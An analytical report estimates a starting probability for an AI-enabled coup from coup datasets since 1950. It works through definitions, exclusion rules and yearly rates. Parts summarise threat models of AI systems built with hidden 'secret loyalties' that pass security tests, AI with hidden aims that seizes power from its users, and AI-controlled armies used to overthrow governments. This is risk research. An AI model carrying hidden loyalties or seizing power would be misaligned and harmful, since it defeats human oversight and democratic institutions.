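# Coup Datasets as a Starting Estimate for the Risk of an AI-Enabled Coup

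## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A coup d'état is a sudden, illegal seizure of a state's executive power by a small group, usually the state's own officers or officials. Political scientists have spent decades listing coups, and the best public lists cover the whole world since about 1950. More recently, researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have begun to warn of an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group seizes a state and relies on advanced AI for work that once needed many human supporters. No such coup has happened, so scholars can only count coups staged without AI. This report therefore asks a narrow question. What odds would one infer from the record of past coups if one knew nothing about AI except that someone might use it to seize a state?

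The question is artificial, since people do know more about AI than that, but it is still worth answering first. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy, that advanced AI could "dramatically increase the risk of coups". How high the risk would become depends on where it starts. If AI triples a yearly risk of 1 in 50, a coup within twenty years becomes more likely than not, whereas tripling a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 gives a twenty-year risk of only about 0.6 percent.

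### What an AI-enabled coup is

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have in mind AI that surpasses the top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. AI in April 2025 was far less capable than this. They estimate that AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of such systems by 2030.

They name three risk factors. The leaders of an institution could replace its human staff with AI systems that obey only those leaders. Someone who controls AI development could build a secret loyalty into the systems, so that they pass every security test and later act for someone whose control over them was hidden. A few executives or officials could also keep the most powerful AI to themselves, which would give them an advantage in planning, hacking and weapons design over everyone who might stop them.

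The factors can reinforce one another, as in one of Forethought's invented scenarios. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development under a single project. The project's head gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders those systems to make every later generation secretly loyal to him. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks built on these later systems. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House. Forethought thinks heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt a coup.

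*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reaches part of the same conclusion by a different route, examining what happens when companies use their most advanced AI systems only in-house. It suggests that a company could accumulate power this way without outsiders noticing, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly. Both works reason from what the technology would permit, which is a good way to establish that something could happen but not to estimate how often it would.

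An AI-enabled coup differs from an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power on their own behalf, but the two can be hard to distinguish. Forethought acknowledges that a plotter might unknowingly rely on AI with hidden aims, win, and then lose power to it. In the discussion under the summary post *AI-enabled coups*, one participant asked which term applies when a leader believes he is in charge but the AI systems keep him on only because it suits them for the moment. The simpler case, where people make the attempt and people end up in power, is the one that matters for a comparison with past coups.

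### Base rates, and how to turn them into odds

Suppose researchers observe 50 countries for 20 years each, and in that time plotters attempt 30 coups and succeed in 15. One country observed for one year is a country-year, so the researchers have 1,000 country-years. These are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. The base rate is how often the event occurred in that class. For successful coups it is 15 in 1,000, or 1.5 percent per country-year, and for attempts it is 3 percent. Someone estimating the chance of a successful coup in one of these countries next year, knowing nothing else about the country, should start from 1.5 percent. This starting probability is the prior, which they then raise or lower based on evidence specific to the country.

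In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson starts with "where the historical evidence leaves us" and then considers AI. He thinks the evidence shows that mature democracies are fairly robust to military coups and less robust to leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power.

A yearly rate can look negligible, while the worry about AI extends over decades. If r is the chance of a coup in one year, the chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − r. The chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one coup in n years is whatever remains:

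1 − (1 − r)^n

At 1.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one coup is 14 percent over ten years and 36 percent over thirty. Adding up the yearly rates over thirty years gives 0.45, which is the expected number of coups. It is higher than the chance of at least one because some countries have more than one.

The formula also works across countries if n stands for country-years. Two countries over ten years make 20 country-years, and at the same rate the chance of at least one coup is 26 percent. Good Authority, a political science site, explained its coup forecasts for 2017 with a similar case, in which ten countries with a 10 percent risk each should produce one attempt on average. The formula gives a 65 percent chance of at least one attempt among the ten.

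All this assumes that r stays the same and that one year's outcome has no effect on the next. Neither assumption holds exactly for coups, which cluster in certain countries and decades, so the results for long periods are rough. When r changes, the chance of getting through the whole period without a coup is the product of the chances for each year. Nine years at 1 percent and one year at 20 percent give a 27 percent risk over the decade, mostly from the one bad year. This matters for AI because the danger might well be concentrated in a short period when one group is far ahead of all others.

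Deciding which cases belong in the reference class is much harder than the arithmetic. Suppose that ten of the 50 invented countries are rich and that none of them had a coup. The base rate for the other forty rises to 15 in 800, or 1.9 percent. For the rich ones it is 0 in 200, but this does not show that they run no risk. Even if their true rate were 1.5 percent, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no coups in 200 country-years. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer events to learn from, and there is no general rule for balancing the two.

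The choice of period raises the same difficulty. In a discussion on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, one forecaster refitted a series of yearly coup counts using only the years 2000 to 2023. The later starting date alone lowered the estimate somewhat, to about one successful coup a year and a roughly 65 percent chance of at least one in any calendar year.

### Why start with coups

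*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts worldwide, 227 of them successful. Powell and Thyne, both political scientists, still update the list. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center uses a wider definition and lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, including 281 conspiracies that never became open attempts.

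Coups are a better comparison for an AI-enabled coup than the other ways in which governments fall. Revolutions and civil wars involve masses of people, and Powell and Thyne exclude them from their list for that reason. An AI-enabled coup is alarming because it would need almost nobody. Conventional coups have sometimes come fairly close to that, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough where they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Foreign conquest comes from outside the state. Democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on executive power one at a time, resembles some of Forethought's scenarios, but it is hard to assign to a particular year, which makes it hard to calculate a yearly rate. On AXRP, Davidson describes a military coup as an abrupt and illegal shift of power. Most of the AI scenarios end with that kind of shift.

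Coups also leave a good record by the standards of political violence. Claude Welch, who studied African armies, wrote in 1970 that a coup is a "sharp, clear event, easy to date". Powell and Thyne think this was too optimistic. A change of chief executive is easy to identify, but failed attempts are less clear, and plots and rumours are even less so. Even so, the lists rest on checkable evidence. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event. Powell provisionally entered the coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, the day it took place, with the outcome to be coded within a week. In the notice of that entry, he also promised substantial revisions to the whole dataset, so any rate computed from it may change.

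Writers on AI risk already compare AI takeovers to coups, though usually to one coup at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden takeover by AI. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 percent only six months earlier, but the armed forces still overthrew him. The case illustrates how fast a coup can move and how little popular support may help against it, but it is no guide to frequency. It is famous because the plotters won, and Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts from 1950 to 2010 contains 230 that failed.

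### The inference and its five premises

One way to estimate the risk of an AI-enabled coup is to take the percentage of past country-years in which a successful coup occurred and infer that the yearly chance of an AI-enabled coup in a country that leads in AI, currently the United States or China, is about the same. This assumes that AI-enabled coups will replace older kinds of coup once the technology exists, rather than adding a separate risk.

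The inference needs five premises. If one fails, the coup record can still be useful, because we can often tell whether the failure makes the estimate too high or too low. For example, an estimate based on the average country is too high for a country that is safer than average, and one based on coups that needed many helpers may be too low for coups that need none. Other failures affect how much harm a coup would do, not how likely it is. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful once its leaders have held power for seven days, whereas Forethought worries about rulers whom nobody could ever remove.

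1. An AI-enabled coup is the kind of event that the datasets list. This is doubtful for two of Forethought's three likeliest culprits. A head of state who illegally seizes further powers commits a self-coup, which Powell and Thyne leave out, and the head of a private AI company may hold no state office at all.

2. Recorded frequency measures the risk fairly. Powell and Thyne relied heavily on Western newspapers, and they acknowledge that they may have missed attempts in countries where few foreign reporters worked. They also exclude plots that never came into the open, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. A country could come close to a coup several times and leave no trace in the count.

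3. The past period resembles the coming one. Coup attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and had become much rarer by 2010. An average over the whole period since 1950 therefore gives a good deal of weight to a world of new states and Cold War rivalries, and someone who starts the count later will get a different prior.

4. The average country resembles the leading AI states. Davidson calls coups "very rare in robust democracies", and the United States has far more wealth and older institutions than most places where coups have happened. China is no democracy, but it too is far from typical of the countries on the lists. Of the five premises, this one does most to determine the size of the starting figure.

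5. AI leaves the way coups are made and won largely unchanged. Forethought's whole argument is a denial of this premise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the same side: even dictators now need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and they would no longer need one if obedient AI could do that work. The paper adds that armies under AI control could make coups more likely, whether through subversion by insiders, hidden backdoors or hacking. The disagreement is partly about technology and partly about what kept coups rare in stable countries to begin with. If it was mainly that soldiers and officials would refuse to take part, then the low rates of the past depended on people whom a future plotter might be able to do without.

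## What each dataset counts as a coup

The datasets can only provide a starting estimate if an AI-enabled coup is the kind of event they list. Political scientists wrote both definitions with soldiers and politicians in mind, and neither mentions software. But each specifies who must act, against whom and by what means, which is enough to infer how the datasets' coders would probably classify a coup staged with AI.

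The meaning of "coup" has changed over time. *A Coup at the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 used it for bold acts that princes took outside the law, supposedly for the common good. After the French Revolution, writers also used it for attacks on rulers, and by 1907 an American dictionary defined it as the subversion of an existing government. Scholars who watched armies take power across Africa, Latin America, South Asia and the Middle East in the 1960s and 1970s often narrowed it further, to coups by the armed forces. A president who used AI to escape the control of courts and legislators would be staging a coup in Naudé's sense, but not in the sense most specialists use today.

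### A definition built around the sitting executive

Powell and Thyne count "illegal and overt attempts" to remove the chief executive, provided that the people behind them are soldiers or other elites who belong to the state. They arrived at this definition by comparing 14 earlier studies, which disagreed much more about who can stage a coup than about whom it must target.

Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup only if it targets the state's main leader, which excludes milder ways of putting pressure on a government. A rebellion by Nepalese police against their officers over poor food rations was a mutiny, because the police never directly challenged the prime minister. Powell and Thyne also exclude a 1959 case in Argentina, where military pressure forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign but Frondizi himself stayed in office.

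The perpetrators must belong to the state, but they can be soldiers, police or civilian members of the government. Half of the earlier studies counted only coups by the armed forces or other security services. Powell and Thyne thought this would bias the list towards successes, because civilians often start a coup and the military decides later whether it will work. A military-only definition would miss Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's coup attempt in Senegal in 1962, which failed for lack of support across the army. Some other studies allowed almost any organised group, which risked mixing coups with revolutions and civil wars.

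*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) presents a dataset of the people who led coups from 1950 to 2020. Soldiers led most of these coups, and civilians led only a small number. Any rate computed from such data is therefore mainly a rate of coups by soldiers, even where the definition includes coups led by others.

The requirement that plotters come from inside the state also excludes foreign conquest. Powell and Thyne allow foreign involvement only in a supporting role. They count the 1953 coup in Iran because Iranians overthrew Prime Minister Mosaddeq, although the CIA had a large part in it and it probably would not have happened otherwise. They don't count the removal of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979, because Tanzania's army drove him out.

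The attempt must also be illegal. During mass protests in Thailand in 2008, General Anupong publicly advised the prime minister to step down, which does not count because it was legal. The attempt need not be violent. Powell and Thyne set no minimum number of deaths and observe that most coups are bloodless, so a coup in which robots met no resistance would not be excluded for its lack of deaths.

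"Overt" means that somebody has visibly moved to take power. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot. Powell and Thyne leave this case out because nobody had tried to take over the government, and nobody can know whether the officers would have. They also leave out attempts that come to light only as accusations in a later trial. If an engineer built a secret loyalty into military AI systems and activated it three years later, the coup attempt would enter the list in the year of activation, but it would never be listed if auditors discovered the loyalty before then.

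Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". By this rule, the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed, because the plotters deposed him for only three days. The political scientist Rosemary O'Kane instead counts a coup as successful if the conspirators install a government of their own choosing. Powell and Thyne think this requires too much knowledge of motives, since some plotters want to remove a leader without taking his place. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, the coup leaders held elections and banned members of the military from standing. A week in power is easier to verify, but it doesn't show what happened in the years that followed.

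The wording on Powell's website now allows for power held by the perpetrators "or their agents". This would make it easier to count a coup whose plotter ruled through a figurehead. No coder has yet had to decide whether an AI system could be an agent in this sense.

### How 2,141 candidates became 457 attempts

Powell and Thyne merged the 14 earlier sources into a list of 2,141 candidate events from 1950 to 2006. Many lacked a month or a day. Powell and Thyne matched 882 candidates to better-dated entries, leaving 1,259 to check. At least two sources agreed on the exact date and outcome for 377 of those, and Powell and Thyne confirmed another 73 from historical records. They then searched the news from 1950 to 2010 and added seven cases that the earlier lists lacked, which brought the published dataset to 457 attempts.

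They rejected the other 809 candidates on the following grounds.

| Reason for exclusion | Candidates |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the event happened | 171 |
| No overt attempt to take power | 167 |
| Fighting by rebels or insurgents | 153 |
| Too vague to match to a known event | 89 |
| Seizure of power by the sitting leader | 52 |
| Challenge not aimed at the chief executive | 46 |
| Legal attempt to remove the executive | 45 |
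| Popular protest | 43 |
| Assassination attempt from outside the government, or without a wider plot | 25 |
| Effort by a foreign government or mercenaries | 18 |

The article's text gives 139 vague cases, which must be an error. The article's percentages imply 89, and the categories add up to 809 only with that number.

Most of these exclusions have little to do with AI, since researchers would want to remove vague or undocumented events whatever they were studying. The exclusion of 52 seizures by sitting leaders is more relevant, because heads of state are among the three groups that Forethought considers most likely to carry out an AI-enabled coup. Powell and Thyne give the example of Khaled el-Azm, who became prime minister of Syria in 1962 through a vote in the assembly, dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. They exclude those steps because they judge them constitutional. They also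 exclude his later attempt to take powers that the constitution did not give him, because the leader himself was responsible.

Some of the 46 challenges that targeted someone other than the chief executive also resemble AI scenarios. In December 1964, South Vietnamese generals dissolved the provisional legislature and the High National Council and arrested political leaders. They did not try to remove President Phan Khac Suu, so the event is missing from the list. A military that controlled the state's AI systems might also keep a powerless president in office.

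Anyone who disagrees with these decisions can reverse them because, according to the dataset's codebook, Powell and Thyne published the whole file of candidates along with the final list and marked the reason for each exclusion. An analyst could put the self-coups back in and still leave out the protests. The final list is much sparser. It gives only the country, the date, the outcome and a source, not who the plotters were or how they acted, so it wouldn't distinguish a coup that used AI from one that used tanks.

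The largest category is the 171 events for which Powell and Thyne found no evidence. Some of these may be real coups, because Powell and Thyne acknowledge gaps in press coverage and 77 percent of the sources they cite are from the *New York Times*. They checked whether these events were concentrated in certain regions or periods. The proportion was somewhat higher in the regions that Western reporters covered least, but neither the regional differences nor the trend over time was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, though the check cannot detect coups that all 14 earlier sources also missed.

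### A wider definition and a growing list

The Cline Center's definition of a coup covers a broader range of targets. *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) defines a coup as an organised effort to remove a national government's executive suddenly and irregularly, or to strip the top level of any other branch of its power. An attack on a legislature or a supreme court can therefore count even if the president is safe. The South Vietnamese generals' actions in 1964 would seem to qualify.

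The Center applies five criteria:

- One or more people must have initiated the coup.
- The target must have real control over national policy.
- The threat to the leaders' hold on power must be credible.
- The plotters must use illegal or irregular means.
- The effort must be organised, which excludes purely spontaneous acts.

None of the five requires the plotters to belong to the state. Their relationship to the government determines only which type of coup the Center records. In a military coup, the initiators come from the armed forces. Illegally disabling the legislature or the courts is enough to qualify as an auto-coup, the Center's name for a self-coup. In a dissident coup, the initiators are a small group of discontented people, who can be former officials, religious leaders, civilians or business owners. The Center acknowledges that other researchers would call some of these events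 insurgencies, and lets users choose the narrower or the wider set.

One event can have several labels. The Center's director, Scott Althaus, said in an interview with the university's news service (Illinois News Bureau, *Why was the Jan. 6 assault on the US Capitol considered an …*) that more than a third of the 975 events then listed had at least two. Dissident coups made up nearly 30 percent of the events, and auto-coups less than 5 percent. The Center listed 40 auto-coups, fewer than the 52 seizures by sitting leaders that Powell and Thyne had found and discarded, even though it covered a longer period. So in 2022 even the dataset that counts auto-coups may have been missing some.

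The Cline Center also records how far each event went. If the authorities stop a plot before anyone acts, it is a conspiracy. Once the plotters act, it is an attempt, and if they remove the target or seize its authority, the coup is successful. A secret loyalty discovered in a government's AI systems could count as a conspiracy if someone had organised it to take power and two independent sources reported it.

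A broad definition gives coders more events to find, and they have kept adding them to the dataset. The first version, from 2013, covered 1945 to 2005. Version 2.0.0, from November 2020, extended the period to 2019 and dropped events with fewer than two sources or irreconcilable dates. It contained 943 events, according to the Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Coup* (2021). By February 2026 the total had reached 1,161, an increase of 23 percent in just over five years.

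Only part of this increase reflects new coups. According to the Cline Center's version history, its researchers added 94 events in January 2025, 66 of them from re-examining candidates that Powell and Thyne had discarded. In February 2026 they added another 67, including 47 from Colpus, a coup dataset published by other scholars. Events from these two sources make up more than half of the growth since 2020. Conspiracies account for 100 of the 218 additional events, and successful coups for only 46. The total rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2026 largely because of the coders' work, so the rise doesn't show that coups became a quarter more common.

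The coders also revise how they classify individual events. They first listed an event in Brazil in December 2022 as an attempted coup and later reclassified it as a conspiracy. They have revised their coding of events as old as one in Brazil in 1945. Adding or removing an attempt in this way changes the attempt rate even though nothing new has happened in the country.

Colpus, introduced in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021), was designed to capture what coup-makers were trying to achieve. It separates coups that replace the leader but keep the same ruling group from coups that substantially change the group in power. A general who used AI to oust a president and then governed with the same officers and ministers would fall into the first category. Forethought's scenarios mostly go further, because a ruler with obedient AI might have no ruling group to keep.

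The datasets are not independent evidence, because their compilers borrow from one another. The Cline Center began with several sources that Powell and Thyne also used, including Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups and the list of the Center for Systemic Peace, a research group on political violence. It later added Powell and Thyne's own data. The datasets may therefore agree that a coup happened because they both rely on the same older entry. When they disagree, it is usually because they define a coup differently, and the best-known example is the United States.

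### The attack on the US Capitol

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election victory. Two days later the Cline Center said it could not yet classify the event. The attack had plainly threatened the power of Congress, but it was unclear whether the attackers wanted to change who governed or only to disrupt the session, and whether anyone had planned it.

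By 27 January the Cline Center had settled both points and called the event an attempted dissident coup. It concluded that at least one group had organised and equipped itself for violence, and that at least one had meant to keep Trump in office after his term ended. *Was the storming of the US Capitol a coup?* (Jacobson 2021) reports that six researchers reviewed the evidence separately and had to agree unanimously. In December 2022, after congressional hearings and further investigations, the Center also labelled the event an attempted auto-coup, because it had found credible evidence that Trump was actively involved in trying to displace the authority of Congress.

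Under Powell and Thyne's definition, 6 January was not a coup attempt because a coup targets the incumbent, and the incumbent was Trump. Biden was only the presumed successor (Powell 2023, *Why We Don't Call January 6 a Coup*). Powell denies that scholars are more lenient toward the United States. They generally did not call it a coup when Yahya Jammeh tried to ignore his defeat in the Gambia's 2016 election, or when Laurent Gbagbo did the same in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010. Powell suspects that the United States is instead judged more strictly. The Center for Systemic Peace added 6 January to its list of attempted coups, even though its own rules exclude self-coups and it had left out the similar cases abroad.

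Powell is right that a list needs consistent rules, but he and his colleagues overstate how much specialists agree. *A Coup at the Capitol?* includes the Cline Center's definition in a table of 13 and then says that all 13 require an attack on an incumbent in power. This is true of the first half of the Cline definition but not the second, which is about displacing the authority of a branch of government and covers 6 January.

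Powell's more useful argument is that governments usually guard against coups by strengthening the incumbent against potential challengers, which doesn't help when the incumbent is the danger. Likewise, giving the president exclusive control of the armed forces' AI systems would make a coup by a general harder but a self-coup easier. An analyst who combined both kinds of event into one rate might still get a reasonable estimate of the total risk, but could not use it to choose between safeguards.

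Good Authority's *Was the U.S. Capitol riot really a coup?* argues that a coup involves a branch of government using state forces to try to seize power, while the people bearing arms at the Capitol were civilians. By this definition, an attempt to seize power with a company's own robots would not be a coup, however effective the robots were. Neither dataset requires the use of state forces. Powell and Thyne's definition depends on whether the plotters belong to the state, not on who owns the weapons.

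The only other US entry in the Cline data at the time of the 2021 ruling was a 1948 conspiracy, for which the government prosecuted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party under a law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. *With coup label, Capitol rioters join communist party in plotting against USA*, a CNN story carried by the local station KTVZ, reported that the researchers were also considering a 1996 case in which white supremacists who hoped to found a separate nation murdered an Arkansas family.

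In a letter published in the People's World article *Historians say CNN wrong to compare Communists to Trump's coup plotters*, more than 35 historians and other academics objected to the comparison between the Communists and the Capitol rioters. People's World descends from a Communist newspaper and has an obvious interest in the matter, but coders should take seriously the letter's point that prosecutors never charged the eleven with an overt act. The evidence consisted largely of published writings and testimony from paid informants, some of whom later recanted. The signatories also noted that the Cline Center itself calls the case a conspiracy, not an attempt. Even so, this is the kind of event Powell and Thyne had in mind when they excluded plots known only from a prosecution.

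Both of these US entries therefore depend on the wider definition and would not count under Powell and Thyne's. Neither succeeded. The United States has either no coup attempts on record or one, depending largely on which definition the analyst chooses.

### Four hypothetical coups with AI

The table applies both definitions to four invented cases. It assumes that the plotters break the law and that the public finds out.

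| Case | Powell and Thyne | Cline Center |
|---|---|---|
| A general uses autonomous weapons to depose the president | Yes | Yes, as a military coup |
| A president replaces officials with loyal AI, then uses it to shut down the legislature | No, because the sitting executive is the perpetrator | Yes, as an auto-coup |
| The chief executive of an AI company seizes the state | No, unless officers or officials help to lead the attempt | Yes, as a dissident coup |
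| A foreign power removes a government through secretly loyal AI systems | No, unless people inside the state take the leading role | Probably, if a domestic group takes part; otherwise unclear |

The general's case is easy because neither definition sets a minimum number of participants. It becomes harder if the general acts alone and his drones kill the president. Powell and Thyne exclude assassination attempts unless they find evidence of both a bid to take over the government and a larger conspiracy. In the past, a takeover bid almost always involved a conspiracy, since nobody could take over a government single-handed. With AI, one person could attempt it without conspirators, and coders would have to decide whether a man and his drones amount to a conspiracy. The Cline Center's criteria are easier to apply here, because a single initiator is enough if the effort is organised.

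How the datasets classify the president's actions depends on when he breaks the law. Replacing civil servants with AI might be legal, in which case even the Cline Center would have nothing to record. His actions would become an auto-coup when he used the AI to take over the powers of the legislature or the courts. Coders can date an abrupt event of this sort, such as the South Korean president's declaration of martial law in December 2024. They would find it much harder to date an auto-coup in which a president's AI systems quietly ignored court orders for several years.

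The Cline Center's description of dissident coups mentions business owners, so it fits the company executive almost word for word. Powell and Thyne would probably treat his attempt as a rebellion, the label in their codebook for most challenges from outside the state. This boundary could prove rather arbitrary. In Forethought's scenario of a single government AI project, the project's head would presumably be a state official, so Powell and Thyne would count his attempt. They might not count it if he ran the same systems as a private contractor and gave them the same orders. The historical record of dissident coups is also a poor guide to the executive's chances. Illinois News Bureau reports that 16 percent of dissident coups succeeded, against 56 percent of military coups, but few past dissidents probably controlled anything comparable to an army.

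The foreign case is the hardest of the four to classify. Both datasets allow for foreign support, and the Cline Center has a variable for the involvement of foreign governments, although it does not record which ones. An older version of its data calls such events "foreign-backed", which suggests that someone inside the country also takes part. CSP/INSCR's *Coup Data Codebook 2018* (2018), the guide to the Center for Systemic Peace's list, classes the removal of a leader by an invading army as a change of leadership but not a coup. If AI systems working inside the state were secretly loyal to a foreign power, that power would need neither an invading army nor local allies.

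Luttwak's 1968 definition fits an AI-enabled coup better than the newer ones do. As Powell and colleagues quote it, a coup begins with "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to take control of the rest. A compromised AI system that ran military communications would be such a segment. Powell and Thyne, however, define the perpetrators as elites, a term that would be hard to apply to software.

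So the narrower list could record an AI-enabled coup by generals or other insiders, including ministers and the head of a government AI project. The Cline data could also record self-coups and coups by company executives. Neither could record a takeover in which nobody visibly loses office or authority. For example, an executive might control a government through officials who keep their posts but depend on his systems for everything they do, or a president might keep power while staying within the letter of the law. In *A Coup at the Capitol?*, Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba propose classifying violations by whether they remove a leader or keep one in power, and by whether the means are at least ostensibly constitutional. The president would fall into their category of leaders kept in power by ostensibly constitutional means, which neither dataset counts as a coup.

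The effect of the narrower definition on the estimate is easiest to judge for self-coups. Adding the 52 self-coups that Powell and Thyne discarded would raise their count of attempts by about 11 percent. If three quarters of those succeeded, the share Illinois News Bureau reports for auto-coups, their count of successful coups would rise by about 17 percent. Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about AI itself, but they could be too small for the United States if Davidson is right that leaders are a greater threat to mature democracies than armies are.

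## How often coups are attempted and how often they succeed

Researchers argue mostly about how many coups to count, but a coup rate also depends on which countries and years are included. The main question here is whether the recorded rate fairly measures the risk.

### Rates from Powell and Thyne's list

Powell and Thyne's original list contains 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. Over those 61 years, the world averaged 7.5 attempts and 3.7 successes a year. Powell and Thyne also give a mean success rate of 48 percent for the same period, presumably an average of yearly percentages, which gives a year with few attempts the same weight as a year with many.

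By the end of 2023 the list had grown to 491 attempts, 245 of them successful, in slightly more than 12,000 country-years. This gives the three rates for the whole period:

- Attempt rate: 491 / 12,000 = 4.1 percent per country-year
- Success share: 245 / 491 = 49.9 percent
- Successful-coup rate: 245 / 12,000 = 2.0 percent per country-year

The average country thus had a successful coup about once every fifty years. At that rate, the formula for longer periods gives an 18 percent chance of at least one successful coup in ten years.

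The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for US policymakers, still puts the total since 1950 at "more than 490". Coup attempts have continued since 2023. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) describes successful coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and a failed one in Benin, all within eight weeks. In Niger, General Tiani's government survived an attempt in August 2026, according to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup*. Adding these four attempts brings the totals to 495 attempts and 247 successes, which leaves the success rate at 49.9 percent.

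The "substantial revisions" announced on Powell and Thyne's website in August could change the totals more. But halving the rate of successful coups would require removing more than 120 of them, which seems unlikely for a list that has been maintained for fifteen years.

### Rates from the Cline Center's data

Version 2.2.2 of the Cline Center's dataset contains 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. The Center uses "attempted" only for coups that failed, whereas Powell and Thyne also count successful coups as attempts. The comparable total is therefore 472 + 408 = 880 attempts, of which 53.6 percent succeeded. If conspiracies count as failures, the success rate falls to 472 / 1,161 = 40.7 percent.

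The higher success rate covers only plotters who moved against the government. The lower rate also includes plotters whom the authorities caught beforehand, so it is closer to the chances of success for someone who has only begun to plan. It is probably still too high, because many people abandon their plans without anyone finding out.

Turning these totals into yearly rates requires an estimate of the number of country-years between 1945 and early 2026. The 12,000 country-years from 1950 to 2023 average about 162 countries a year, and seven more years at that average bring the total to roughly 13,000. The attempt rate is then 880 / 13,000 = 6.8 percent, and the successful-coup rate is 472 / 13,000 = 3.6 percent. Conspiracies add 281 / 13,000 = 2.2 percent.

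### A panel in which 8 percent of country-years saw a coup

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses an earlier version of the Cline data to estimate a model of how plotters coordinate. Its dataset has one row for each country in each year. If a country had several coups in one year, the row records only that it had a coup and whether any succeeded.

Their panel has 10,764 country-years, of which 9,925 had no coup, 463 had a failed coup, and 376 had a successful one. This means (463 + 376) / 10,764 = 7.8 percent of country-years had a coup attempt, which they round to 8 percent. The successful-coup rate is 376 / 10,764 = 3.5 percent, close to the 3.6 percent estimated above. The paper gives the frequency of attempts as 6.8 percent in one passage, but this must be an error, since the counts and the model's fitted constant both give 7.8 percent.

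The panel probably covers 138 countries for every year from 1945 to 2022, the period of the Cline release that Baker and colleagues cite. It has exactly 138 × 78 rows, and dividing its 839 country-years with coup activity by 78 gives 10.76, the yearly average they report. The paper describes the panel as covering about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, but that would give only 130 × 72 = 9,360 rows. If the panel does cover every year from 1945, former colonies have rows for years before independence, when they had no national government to overthrow, and including those years makes the rate too low. The panel also has fewer countries than the average of 162 used for the rates from Powell and Thyne's list. If the missing countries are mostly ones without coups, leaving them out makes the rate too high.

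The 463 failures include conspiracies. The next release of the Cline Center's data, version 2.1.3, lists only 352 failed attempts through 2023. The panel could not contain 463 country-years with failed attempts, especially since it covers a slightly shorter period and counts several failures in one year only once. The paper's own breakdown confirms this. Baker and colleagues use the Cline labels to sort coups by the strength of the attack, treating conspiracies as weak attacks and popular coups as strong ones:

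| Type of coup | Failed | Successful | Success share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy (weak) | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 254 | 305 | 54.6% |
| Popular (strong) | 11 | 71 | 86.6% |

Conspiracies have zero successes because of how the Cline Center defines them, so the zero does not show that small groups always fail. Small groups could also have carried out most of the 305 successes in the middle row, since the label "popular" applies only to coups with broad participation.

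Without the 198 conspiracies, 641 country-years remain. The rate falls from 7.8 to 6.0 percent (641 / 10,764), and the success share rises from 44.8 percent (376 / 839) to 58.7 percent (376 / 641). The 58.7 percent may be slightly too high because a country-year with both a failed and a successful coup apparently counts only as a success.

The next table leaves conspiracies out of all three sources.

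| | Powell and Thyne, 1950–2023 | Cline Center, 1945–early 2026 | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Events | Events | Country-years with an event |
| Attempts | 491 | 880 | 641 |
| Successes | 245 | 472 | 376 |
| Country-years | About 12,000 | About 13,000 (estimated) | 10,764 |
| Attempt rate | 4.1% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Success share | 49.9% | 53.6% | 58.7% |
| Successful-coup rate | 2.0% | 3.6% | 3.5% |

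### Why the same world gives both 4 and 8 percent

The attempt rate is 4.1 percent on Powell and Thyne's list and 7.8 percent in the panel. Conspiracies account for almost half of this gap, and removing them lowers the panel's rate to 6.0 percent. The choice of countries may explain some of the rest. If the panel covered 162 countries and the additional ones had no coups, its rate would fall further, to 641 / (162 × 78) = 5.1 percent.

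The remaining percentage point comes mostly from the Cline Center's wider definition. The definition's effect is probably larger than one point, because the two rates also use different units. The 4.1 percent rate is based on the number of attempts, and Powell and Thyne's codebook allows up to four in a single country-year. Their 491 attempts therefore fall in fewer than 491 country-years, so the share of country-years with an attempt must be below 4.1 percent.

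A stricter or looser definition can greatly change the rate. If Powell and Thyne had accepted all 1,259 distinct candidates from earlier lists, their attempt rate would have been nearly three times as high.

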